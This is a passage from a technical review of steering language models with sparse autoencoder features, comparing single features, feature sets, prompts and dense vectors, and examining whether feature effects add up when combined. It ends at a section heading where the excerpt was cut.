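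Several of the other results are less convincing than the paper suggests. The researchers name creativity as the clearest gain from openness, but raising that feature left the creativity score unchanged at 0.63. Raising agreeableness did not change the scores for managing anger and ethical competence, which moved only when the researchers lowered the feature. Some tests were also very small. All the scores for organisational skill are multiples of one eleventh, so the rise from 0.55 to 0.64 under extraversion apparently came from a single question.

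Even a perfectly coherent pattern would have a simpler explanation: people who sound outgoing in the training data also tend to make outgoing choices, so anything that gives the model an outgoing voice, including a prompt, should shift related behaviours together. The activations don't clearly identify the features as traits either. In 99.7% of the sentences examined for the conscientiousness feature, a full stop was among the tokens that activated it most strongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the feature may summarise the sentence at that point, but its firing pattern alone wouldn't identify it as conscientiousness. Another feature fired on 88% of conscientious sentences and 10% of careless ones, but steering with it had almost no effect on the answers.

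*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studied how models begin to reason step by step. Models usually do better on arithmetic problems when prompted to work through them, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers compared activations under these prompts and under prompts for the answer only. They then steered with each promising feature on training questions and kept the ones that helped. They ended up with one feature for each of the two Llama models and sets of five or ten for the Qwen and Gemma models.

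In the main experiment, the model was told to answer directly and was steered only while it produced the first token. Steering raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 24.5% to 73.3%. Chain-of-thought prompting gave 79.3% but used 234 tokens per answer, compared with 83 for steering. Steering ten features in Gemma 3 4B raised its accuracy from 8.4% to 74.0%. Steering randomly chosen features in the Llama model gave 26.1% on average, so the choice of features mattered.

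He and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting activates features that trigger a latent reasoning mechanism, and that steering can trigger it too. They observed that the model started to write out its working. In one of their examples from Llama 3.1 8B, the most likely first token without steering was part of an answer, such as a dollar sign or a number, and with steering it became "Let". After writing "Let", a model will probably set up the problem, and models solve problems more often when they set them up first. The feature's only effect might therefore be to produce a good opening word. Making the model begin with "Let" without steering would show how much of the gain comes from that word. Steering may also have some effect beyond the opening word, because the altered activations can still influence later tokens through attention.

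Their suppression experiment goes beyond the opening word. In Qwen3 4B, they subtracted the contributions of 25 features throughout the prompt and the answer while asking for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K, although the answers were as long as before, and from 98.8% to 62.8% on a logic task. The subtraction evidently removed something the model needed, but general damage to the model could account for some of the fall, because the researchers scaled the subtraction instead of setting the features to zero and didn't report the same subtraction with 25 random features.

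The sets also varied with the questions used to find them. Only about four or five of the top 25 candidate features from GSM8K were also in the top 25 from either of the two other benchmarks. Even so, the feature found with graduate-level science questions improved accuracy on GSM8K, though not on the science questions themselves. Whether such features represent reasoning at all is disputed, as discussed below.

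Measurements taken without steering only weakly link the Llama feature to the model's normal behaviour. Over the first 20 tokens, the feature's peak activation averaged 0.10 under chain-of-thought prompts and 0.01 under direct ones, with a standard deviation of 0.41 in the chain-of-thought group. He and colleagues call this a strong association, but the correlation with the type of prompt was only 0.14, or about 2% of the variance. The feature's activation also didn't predict whether an answer was right. If chain-of-thought prompts normally worked by switching on this feature, it should be clearly active on most of them. These results suggest that activating the feature is one way to start the model reasoning, but that prompts usually start it some other way.

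## Does steering with several features work better than steering with one?

Deng and colleagues' groups of features steered better than the best single feature, but they also changed the activations more. A well-tuned set should never do worse than its best member, because a researcher can set the other strengths to zero. A useful test would therefore measure how much the set gains over that member when both interventions are equally large and equally tuned.

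### What a fair comparison needs

In most SAEs each decoder direction has length 1, so adding a feature with strength a moves the residual stream by a distance of a. Adding two features at that strength moves it by

a·‖d₁ + d₂‖ = a·√(2 + 2c)

where c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Two directions at right angles (c = 0) give 1.41a. Two near-duplicates with c = 0.8 give 1.90a, and eight features that all have a cosine of 0.8 with one another give 7.27a. If such a set steers better than one of its members, it may only have pushed harder, and the single feature might have done as well at a higher strength.

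The remedy is to rescale the sum v = Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ to length 1 before choosing the strength:

h′ = h + a·v/‖v‖

*Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders* (Gerlach, 2026) rescales the summed directions of small sets of features. Once the sum is rescaled, near-duplicate features can add little. If two directions of equal length have a cosine of c with each other, their sum has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each of them. At c = 0.8 that is 0.95, so steering with the pair is almost the same as steering with either feature alone. At c = 0 it is 0.71, so the pair steers in a substantially different direction from either feature. As long as the features belong to one layer and keep fixed weights, a set of them amounts to a single vector, so comparing a set with one feature means comparing two directions.

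Two vectors of equal length can still have very different effects, because the later layers may respond strongly to one direction and hardly at all to another. Features in different layers don't even form a single vector that one could rescale. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, match interventions by their effect on the output instead. If p₀(t) is the probability of token t without steering and pₐ(t) its probability with steering, they calculate

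D(a) = average over texts of Σₜ p₀(t)·log(p₀(t)/pₐ(t))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each method, they try a range of strengths on a separate set of texts and interpolate to find the strength at which D reaches a common value, 0.05 in the main comparison. If a model gave two tokens a probability of 50% each, those probabilities would have to shift to about 65% and 35% for D to reach 0.05.

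Kaneko and colleagues used this calibration to compare ways of training features, but it would work equally well for comparing one feature with eight. They point out that interventions with the same divergence D can still differ in specificity. One may mostly change the intended words, while another changes unrelated ones.

Steering with several features can score higher than steering with one just because researchers tried more settings. One feature has a single strength to tune and eight features have eight, so researchers usually try many more settings for the set. If all the settings were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the best of 10 scores would exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard errors on average, and the best of 100 by about 2.5. Testing the chosen settings on new prompts removes this advantage.

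The score must also count damage to the text, as AxBench's harmonic mean does. In an example from Jørgensen and Hansen, Gemma 2 9B was asked to say "good evening" in French while steered with a feature for alcohol. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When steered with a feature for China, the model recommended sights in Beijing to someone who had asked about Montgomery, Alabama. That answer also got 2 for concept, but 0 for instruction and therefore 0 overall.

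### Eight Eiffel Tower features against one

The most direct test of one feature against several was an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude by steering an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, towards the Eiffel Tower. The experimenters began with the only clear Eiffel Tower feature they could find in layer 15. The feature's highest recorded activation was 4.77.

The range of useful strengths was narrow and depended on the prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it repeated gibberish. But when the user asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, and the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Above 20, about four times the feature's maximum, the text almost always broke down. Anthropic had clamped its bridge feature to ten times the maximum, and it is unclear why Claude's text did not break down at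 that level.

In a sweep over many strengths, with 50 prompts at each, the best strength was roughly half the typical length of the activation vectors in that layer. If the feature's direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation, steering at this strength turns the vector by about 27 degrees. Weaker steering produced answers that didn't mention the tower, and much stronger steering produced strings such as "E E E E".

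The experimenters graded the steered model's answers to 400 prompts at the best steering strength. The answers averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, but the overall score was 0.44. This is well below 1.00, the harmonic mean of those three averages, because AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each answer's grades before averaging across answers. A zero on any grade makes an answer's overall score zero, and many answers had one. The unsteered model scored 1.67 with a system prompt telling it to mention the tower in every response.

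Clamping the feature instead of adding to it raised the concept grade without lowering the other two. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in Gemma 2, where features scored 0.165 on average when added and 0.088 when clamped. The experimenters suggest, but haven't tested, that clamping may counteract other features that suppress the tower. A stronger push is an unlikely explanation, because clamping never raises a feature by more than adding the same value would. Sampling more cautiously and penalising repeated words improved fluency, but anyone can use those settings with one feature or several.

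The experimenters expected several features to work better than one because SAEs tend to split a concept across features, and activating only one of them might create a pattern the model has never seen. They found 19 features that were clearly about the Eiffel Tower, spread over seven layers, and kept the eight in layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. A grid search over eight strengths would have taken far too many runs, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a running estimate of how the score depends on the strengths and picks each new trial where the estimate is promising. They ran the search once with two features and once with all eight.

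Both sets scored only marginally better than the single feature. Fluency and instruction following improved a little, while the concept grade fell slightly. The scoring method may partly explain this pattern. Fluency and instruction grades were highly correlated (0.8), so a search that maximises the mean of the three grades can raise those two together while lowering the concept grade.

The experimenters offer two explanations for the small gain. First, the features may be redundant. Several of the texts that most strongly activate the layer-15 feature also activate the layer-19 feature. Whatever steering adds at layer 15 stays in the residual stream, so it may already activate the layer-19 feature, and steering with that feature too would mostly repeat the effect. Second, the search may have missed the best combination because each trial was scored on a single prompt, which made the scores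 noisy.

Steering only layer 15 and measuring how active the layer-19 feature becomes would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the layer-19 feature already fires strongly, the features are redundant and a longer search would gain little. The experimenters list this measurement as future work. The result shows that tuning eight strengths was hardly worth the effort for one concrete topic in one model.

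### One good feature or the top five?

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, argues for steering with a single feature because many of the top-k features capture things like punctuation instead of the intended behaviour. He compares the features most active at the last token of the prompt with and without an instruction, and keeps only those that appear just with the instruction.

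One of Xie's tests asked Gemma 2 9B to write entirely in lower case. Three of the top five features were the same with and without the instruction, and their labels concerned requests to web services, technical content and health terms. The other two had labels about audio and punctuation, which don't look relevant either. Yet when he steered with each of these two separately, without the instruction, 91.1% and 92.2% of the answers were in lower case. The instruction alone achieved 80.0%, and the ordinary contrastive vector 95.6%. These percentages fit a test with 90 prompts, which would mean the vector beat the better feature by three answers.

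So a feature that seems to represent punctuation can be the right one to steer with, at least when the goal concerns formatting. Discarding features because of their labels would have removed both features that worked.

The results for answers in JSON, a structured data format, were less favourable to single features:

| Steering towards JSON | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| Contrastive vector | 97.6% |
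| Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt | 67.1% |
| Feature 5340 | 43.9% |
| Feature 720 | 25.6% |
| Feature 7211 | 0% |

All three features have labels about JSON and remained after the subtraction. Two other features, about web requests and programming, were more active but did not help at all.

These tests are good evidence against choosing features by how active they are, but weak evidence against steering with sets of features, because a feature that is equally active with and without the instruction would also have scored low on all the contrastive measures described earlier. Xie steered with one feature at a time and never combined the ones that survived. JSON would have been a good case to try, since features 5340 and 720 each produced part of the effect and the contrastive vector produced nearly all of it.

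The steering strengths also differed, at 2 for the contrastive vector and 200 for the features. These numbers aren't comparable, because the vector, unlike the feature directions, is a mean difference of unspecified length. The comparison would be more convincing if both were scaled to have the same length or to produce the same change in output.

### What happens as the set grows

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* starts with sets of 100 features, the size at which Xie stops. The researchers steered Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B towards three goals: answering from a passage that contradicts the model's memory, writing positive reviews, and continuing provocative text without toxic language. They ranked the features with four scores from earlier in the report (difference in means, SAIF, STA and SpARE's mutual information) and increased the number of features,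 k, from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100.

As more features were added, success generally rose quickly and then levelled off. No method improved throughout, and some got worse. The researchers conclude that features further down the list have little effect or a harmful one, and that the harm eventually outweighs the benefit of the useful features.

The length of the steering vector could produce the same curve. If the features were unrelated and had equal weights, the vector's length would grow with the square root of k, so 1,500 features would push almost four times as hard as 100. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, doubling a good strength was enough to ruin the text. The researchers don't mention rescaling the vector or tuning the strength separately for each k. A decline at large k could therefore mean that the extra features are bad, or only that the combined steering is too strong. On Llama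 2, the difference in means with large sets stopped the model from producing meaningful text, which made the method seem unusually effective against toxicity because gibberish rarely counts as toxic.

Next, the researchers tested whether the 100 highest-ranked features are the best 100. They kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, and did this 32 times. A few of these sets beat the ranked one. If the scores contained no information about ranks 51 to 150, the ranked set would be just another random draw, and about half of the 32 sets should beat it. The result is compatible with a ranking that is useful but imprecise, and with noise in the tests.

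Their own method, NIFS, uses feature splitting to look for better sets. It takes the 2k highest-ranked features as a pool and works down from the top. It makes each feature it reaches a core feature and also selects that feature's nearest neighbours in the pool, meaning those whose directions have the highest cosine with its own. Once it has k features, it multiplies each neighbour's weight by the neighbour's cosine with the most similar core feature, so that less similar neighbours count for less.

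The table shows success rates in per cent for the sets ranked by mutual information:

| | Answers from the passage | Positive reviews | Non-toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B**: no steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 |
| Contrastive vector | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Top-k features | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |
| With neighbours | 71.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 |
| **Gemma 2 2B**: no steering | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
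| Contrastive vector | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Top-k features | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |
| With neighbours | 60.1 | 46.4 | 75.5 |

Adding neighbours helped in all 24 comparisons across both models, all three goals and all four scores, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The largest gain, from 80.8% to 85.3%, was for non-toxic text in Llama 2. The paper's text attributes this gain to SpARE, but the results table shows it for the difference in means, the same combination that broke down with larger sets. In the larger model Gemma 3 12B, neighbours helped in 11 of 12 comparisons, mostly by about two points or less.

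A rough calculation suggests that the neighbours did not help merely by making the vector longer. Suppose 100 unrelated features of equal weight add up to a vector of length 10. Replacing them with 20 core features that each have four neighbours, with all cosines within a group equal to 0.3, gives a length of 14.8 if the neighbours keep their full weight, but only 6.9 if their weights are multiplied by 0.3. The researchers tested both versions, and both beat the plain top-k set in every reported comparison. If length were all that mattered, the longer and shorter vectors probably would not both help. However, the real weights are unequal, and nobody has reported the actual lengths.

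Other controls support the choice of neighbours. These are the success rates for non-toxic text in Gemma 2 2B, in a separate run:

| Features used | Difference in means | SAIF | STA | SpARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top k | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Core features only | 65.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Core and random features | 67.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Ten times as many features | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
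| Core features and neighbours | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |

With the same core features, similar neighbours did 2 to 6 points better than random features from the pool. It is less certain that this was because an SAE had split one concept among them. In the researchers' examples, a feature for anger has neighbours for profanity and negative emotions, as expected, but their cosines with it are only about 0.2. Some of the closest neighbours look unrelated, such as a feature for punctuation marks that has a cosine of 0.44 with a feature for medical test results.

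Gerlach does the opposite and removes similar features. He gives a language model the words that each candidate feature promotes and has it pick the smallest group that covers the concept without duplicates. For joy, the features it kept include one that promotes "happy" and another that promotes "glad". He reports better steering than comparable training-free methods, both for emotions in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and for a broader range of concepts on AxBench. Similar features can thus be worth adding to a set of hundreds but worth removing from a set of five, because each of the five contributes a large share of the vector and a duplicate takes the place of a feature that could cover another aspect of the concept.

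Neither experiment shows how a set of this kind compares with its best single member. The sweep over k started at 100. Drechsel and Herbold compared one feature with up to 128 and saw little difference, but they chose the features for detection.

### Single features against prompts and dense vectors

For most of 2025, AxBench was the standard reference for how well SAE features steer, and it found that they steer poorly. Wu and colleagues compared 12 methods on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma 2 features. For each concept and method, they tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, using five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five to test it.

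They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept. In the table below, detection is the probability that a text containing the concept gets a higher score than one without it. Both columns are averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| A single direction trained on examples (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
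| Difference in mean activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Choosing the feature by detection made it much better at detection but slightly worse at steering. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543, and it also adds one vector at one layer, just as steering with a single feature does. The features' low scores therefore can't be due to using only one direction; either the direction or the label was wrong.

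Labels were a large part of the problem. Wu and colleagues suspected this because Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. The difference-in-means method also used 144 examples of each concept, whereas the labelled feature used none.

Jørgensen and Hansen offered their Stack Exchange labels as a partial rebuttal in 2026. They kept the 50 best matches from each of 11 forums, clamped each feature to 20 different values and generated 20 answers at each value. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B scored roughly 0.6 on average, close to LoRA but well below prompting.

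Jørgensen and Hansen attribute some of the earlier weakness to tuning, writing that AxBench used one steering strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for each concept. The control with random features also suggests that tuning wasn't the main difference. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in the original benchmark. Features selected by the new method did better than random ones even with their old labels, so the method found features that are easier to steer with as well as better labels for them.

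The comparison with LoRA is less reliable. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used more obscure concepts, and did not train LoRA on the new ones. They reran prompting on the new concepts, and its score rose too, possibly because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to follow than a long, automatically generated label. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They also kept only concepts for which the dictionary had a well-matched feature. They didn't manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its SAEs.

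The rebuttal showed that individual SAE features can be useful for steering. The best features nearly matched prompting at making the concept appear. The remaining gap comes mostly from the damage steering does to the rest of the answer, and Jørgensen and Hansen call the technique "controlled damage". A set of features would therefore have to reduce this damage to close the gap. The Eiffel Tower sets reduced it slightly, but their concept grade also fell.

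### Which tasks need a set?

A single feature is often enough when the aim is a topic with a clear feature of its own, such as the Eiffel Tower, or a simple property of the text such as lower case. Starting a chain of reasoning may also take only one. Constant steering with a reasoning feature made Gemma 2 repeat words such as "Since", so Xie let the strength fall with each token t that the model writes:

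aₜ = a·(1/(1 + ωt))ᵏ

In this formula, k is an exponent, not the size of a set. With ω = 1 and k = 3, a strength of 600 at the first token drops to 75 at the second and below 1 by the ninth. Xie reports that a single feature steered this way beat the contrastive vector on mathematics problems. Here the timing of the steering mattered more than the number of features.

Sets are more promising for behaviour that takes many forms. A text can be toxic, or a review positive, in hundreds of ways, and no single feature is likely to cover them all. The large sets beat the contrastive vector on both tasks, by as much as 20 points for positive reviews in Llama 2. But the vector was slightly better than every set at answering from a passage in Gemma 2 2B. A set is also the natural choice when the target has separate parts, such as Deng and colleagues' countries and relations, because each group of features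 does something the other can't.

A set of features can steer better without explaining the model better. An SAE's dictionary is so large that, with enough features and freely chosen weights, a researcher can build practically any steering vector, including the contrastive one or the one that ReFT-r1 learns. If the vector steers well, that is evidence about the vector, which could also have been built from other features. The more features and weights a researcher tunes, the less evidence the set's success provides about any particular feature in it.

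A feature can also be important to the model but useless for controlling it. The pointer-like features that Hoang and colleagues removed were essential for looking up a label in the prompt, but turning them up would not produce any particular word. The most effective way to make Llama talk about the Eiffel Tower was a system prompt, which gives no information about the features the model uses to do it.

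## Do the effects of features add up when they are combined?

Researchers usually read a feature set as a list of parts. If it contains one feature for anger and one for politeness, steering with both should produce text that is angry but polite. This assumes that each feature has the same effect in a set as it has alone. At the layer where the researcher steers, the changes add up because the intervention is a sum of decoder directions. But the later layers aren't linear, so the joint effect on the output can be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, or different in kind.

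### An interaction depends on the scale

Let F₀ be some measure of the output without steering, F₁ and F₂ its values when a researcher steers with one of two features, and F₁₂ its value with both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

I = (F₁₂ − F₀) − (F₁ − F₀) − (F₂ − F₀) = F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂ + F₀

If I is zero, the effects are additive. Whether it is zero depends on how one measures the output. Suppose a word starts with log-odds of −4, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and each of two features adds 2:

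| Measure | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| Loss, −ln p | 4.02 | 2.13 | 0.69 | +0.46 |

The effects add exactly in log-odds. In probability, the features seem to reinforce each other, because each adds only 0.10 alone but together they add 0.48, an interaction of +0.28. In loss, where lower is better, they seem to overlap, because together they lower it by 3.33, which is less than the 3.78 sum of their separate reductions. If the word had started at log-odds of 0, its probability would have been 0.50 with neither feature, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, and the interaction in probability would have been −0.28.

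Logits or log-odds are better than probabilities for studying the model's computation. Logits depend almost linearly on the final residual stream, so an interaction measured in logits comes mostly from the layers after the intervention. An interaction measured in probabilities may come entirely from converting logits into probabilities.

Many experiments with SAEs report loss, which is also curved. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that separate effects on loss need not add up, even for two parts of a single feature. The researchers split each feature's contribution into a part along the main axis of the activations and a part at right angles to it. Over 50 features of Pythia-6.9B, the increases in loss from removing the parts separately totaled 2.23, while those from removing the whole contributions totaled 1.99. In Llama 3.1 8B, the total was smaller for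 the parts (0.73) than for the whole contributions (0.83).

The same problem affects a result about French. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025; not the team that studied countries and capitals) looked for features of Gemma 2 2B that fire mainly on one language. In some layers, removing the top two French features together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of the two separate increases. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint increase about equalled the sum in every layer. They conclude that features of the same language work in synergy.

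Features that are additive in log-odds could produce the same pattern. In the reverse of the example above, removing one feature raises the loss by 1.43, and removing both raises it by more than twice as much, 3.33. When the effects are very small, as they were for Japanese, the loss curve is nearly straight, so the same features look additive in the loss as well. Measuring the logits would show whether any synergy remains.

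### Removing features in every combination

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) made the most direct measurement so far of whether feature effects add up, in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they removed 384 random subsets of the 16 most active features at one layer and token, one subset at a time, and left the error term and all other features unchanged. They measured the output by the logit of the right word, or by the difference between that logit and a wrong word's, to avoid the distortion that probabilities introduce.

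They then fitted an additive model, in which each feature that is kept contributes a fixed amount θᵢ:

F(S) ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the features i in the subset S

They fitted the amounts on 256 subsets and used them to predict F for the other 128. The additivity residual is the share of the variance in F that the additive model does not predict. It is 0 if the effects add up perfectly, and a residual of 0.05 means the additive model explains 95% of the variance.

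The tests covered Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on six behaviours, including copying a name, recalling a fact and making a verb agree with its subject. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement, which Marks and colleagues had studied with feature circuits, the median was between 0.02 and 0.04.

These residuals understate the size of the interactions because they are shares of squared differences. For example, if two features each raise F from 0 to 2 alone, and to 5 together, their joint effect is 25% larger than the sum of their separate effects, but the residual is only 0.02. With a residual of 0.05, the typical prediction error is about 22% of the typical spread in F. The additive description is therefore good but not exact for the features studied, and an individual pair may interact strongly.

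Adding a term for each of the 120 pairs of features removed more than half of the remaining error in most cases, but only 28% for comparing numbers in Gemma. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.978 to 0.996.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether this additivity depends on using the SAE's features. They replaced the 16 features' contributions with 16 random mixtures of them that had the same sum. The features had a lower residual than the mixtures in all 18 cases, but the size of the difference varied. In Mistral, the residual was 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures on subject-verb agreement, but 0.065 and 0.066 on comparing numbers. The mixtures' residual never exceeded 0.18 in any case. Most of the additivity therefore comes from how the model responds to changes of this kind, and using the SAE's features increases it.

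### When additivity gets worse

Additivity was usually weaker in earlier layers. For recalling facts, the residual fell from 0.27 at layer 8 to 0.06 at layer 24 in Mistral, and from 0.28 at layer 8 to 0.09 at layer 27 in Llama. The random mixtures mostly showed the same trend, so part of it arises because fewer layers remain after a later layer to combine the features. For copying names, however, Llama's residual rose from 0.20 at layer 8 to 0.26 at layer 27.

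The size of the change matters too. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. This is what one would expect from a smooth response. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the two changes to the residual stream and H is the matrix of second derivatives of F, then for small changes

I ≈ δ₁ᵀHδ₂

Doubling the changes to both features quadruples their interaction but roughly doubles their separate effects, so the interaction matters more when the changes are larger. Additivity measured at ordinary activations is therefore a poor guide to additivity at ten times a feature's maximum. The gradient estimates described earlier leave out the interaction.

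In a steering test with Llama 3.1 8B, the effects of features were far from additive. Ma and colleagues took 16 of the features that CorrSteer had selected for the exam questions in MMLU-Pro, each from a different layer. They steered with 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. A model that summed the features' separate effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Including interactions between pairs of features reduced this to 39%.

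Unlike the other tests, this one added features instead of removing active ones, and a feature added in an early layer changes what the later additions act on. It also measured accuracy, which is an extreme case of the problem with scales. If the right answer's logit is 1 below the leading answer's and each of two features raises it by 0.6, neither feature alone changes the model's answer, but both together do. The effects add up in logits, but the entire gain in accuracy appears as interaction. Scoring the same 1,024 combinations by the logit of the right answer would show how much of the 0.64 is due to using accuracy as the measure.

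The result still matters for choosing features, because CorrSteer is meant to improve accuracy. Cho and colleagues filtered their candidates by testing each one alone. If the effects of single features predict so little about their combined effect, such a filter may discard features that help in a set and keep others that interfere with each other.

Features can interact by activating each other. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that steering with one feature increased the activation of others in the same layer and in later ones. This is the kind of redundancy suspected among the Eiffel Tower features. They also found that some single features worked better than the whole selected set.

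When suppressing two features together ruins a model's output, the total size of the change may be enough to explain the failure, without any special relationship between the features. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a small test with three features. Suppressing any two of them at a strength of −500 each ruined the model's explanation of an engine, but so did suppressing any one of them at −1000.

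*PolySAE* (2026) builds interactions into the dictionary itself by adding terms to the decoder for features that fire together. One such term links a feature for "coffee" with one for "star" in passages about Starbucks, a meaning that neither feature has alone. The researchers find these pairs from the decoder's weights, so the example is about how to describe an activation. It doesn't show how the language model's output would respond to steering with both features.

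### One vector with four effects

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) shows that additivity can fail badly. The hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. Many researchers also assume that making a direction longer makes its concept more intense, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt built a counterexample to each of these two assumptions in commonly used language models.

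His first counterexample is a single vector v with four strengths, a₁ to a₄. Adding a₁v steers the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and adding a₂v, a₃v or a₄v steers it towards a different one. Each strength has only its intended effect. In the other counterexample, two vectors each steer towards their own task, but their sum steers towards a third task unrelated to either.

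Nothing about a transformer rules this out. Suppose a neuron in a later layer computes

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5)

where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two vectors in the residual stream. With one unit of either vector, the result is zero. With one unit of both, it is 0.5, so the neuron can trigger something that neither vector triggers alone. Neurons with different thresholds can likewise make the effect of a single vector depend on its strength.

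Hewitt trained these vectors by gradient descent rather than finding them among the model's own features. He optimized them to make the desired responses more likely, with a penalty on the KL divergence to limit how far the output distribution moved. A steering vector has hundreds or thousands of adjustable coordinates, and these had to satisfy only a few conditions. The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but they don't show how common the vectors are or whether an SAE would learn them.

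He sees no reason to regard SAE directions or differences between mean activations as more natural than his vectors, especially since vectors trained by gradient descent often steer better. He argues that anyone who objects that his vectors are unnatural should define the distinction precisely and show that it excludes his counterexamples. He accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts.

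His challenge is fair, but steering performance is the wrong test of naturalness here, because a vector can steer well without the model ever producing it. The experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest a more useful criterion, which is whether an intervention changes only contributions already present on the prompt, without making them larger. When Ma and colleagues kept to those limits, the effects of SAE features added up fairly well. A researcher who turns inactive features up well beyond their natural range has no such evidence. Hewitt's vectors show that the combination itself has to be tested, even when each feature works alone. The country and relation groups passed such a test when new pairings produced the right capital or language.

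### Reading a steering vector as a list of features

Additivity also matters when a researcher has a steering vector that works and wants to break it down into features. Adding up the features' effects explains the vector only if the researcher has identified the right ones. Running the vector through the SAE's encoder fails to identify them because, as noted earlier, a steering vector doesn't resemble an activation and features cannot take negative values.

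*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* shows how serious both problems are. The researchers made a contrastive vector in Gemma 2 2B for corrigibility, the willingness to be corrected. When they encoded it, feature 4888 was the strongest, with an activation of 95.0. The same feature was also the strongest when they encoded a vector of zeros, at 89.1. Four of the top five features were the same for both vectors.

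The encoder's bias causes this. Ordinary activations always have a large negative component along the direction of feature 4888, and the SAE has learned a bias of 86.2 to cancel it. Subtracting one group's activations from the other's removes this component from the steering vector, but the encoder still adds the bias. Scaling the steering vector to the length of an ordinary activation doesn't help, because the component is still missing.

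Negative values cause a different error. Of the features that fired on either group of prompts, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative group, and the encoder misses all of these. It can also report the wrong feature. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts, and its direction is roughly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine −0.82). Lowering 14004 is therefore similar to raising 3517, and the encoder reported 3517 as active, although 3517 rarely fired on either group.

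Gradient pursuit, an alternative to the encoder, avoids the first problem because its calculation includes no bias. It approximates the vector with decoder directions, repeatedly adding the one that best matches the part of the vector not yet accounted for and readjusting the weights. In Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, it reduced a direction for refusal to two features related to refusing, and their combination worked at least as well as the original direction in a test with 100 prompts.

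Even a good approximation doesn't settle which features the vector represents. If the weights must be positive, a fall of 1 in feature 14004 can appear as a rise of 0.82 in feature 3517, which reproduces about two thirds of the original change's squared length. If negative weights are allowed, the method can use either description and picks whichever fits slightly better. Contrastive selection at least shows which of the two features changed, because it encodes the two groups of texts before subtracting.

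In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested decomposition on a much larger scale, with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. He reasoned that if a steering vector represents a concept, the SAE feature for that concept should be among the vector's top 20 features. This happened in at most 0.4% of cases, no more often than expected by chance. The result is strong evidence against interpreting steering vectors by their top features. It is weaker evidence that the vectors don't represent the concepts, because the decomposition may fail, or the concept may be spread over features with other labels.

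### States that no prompt produces

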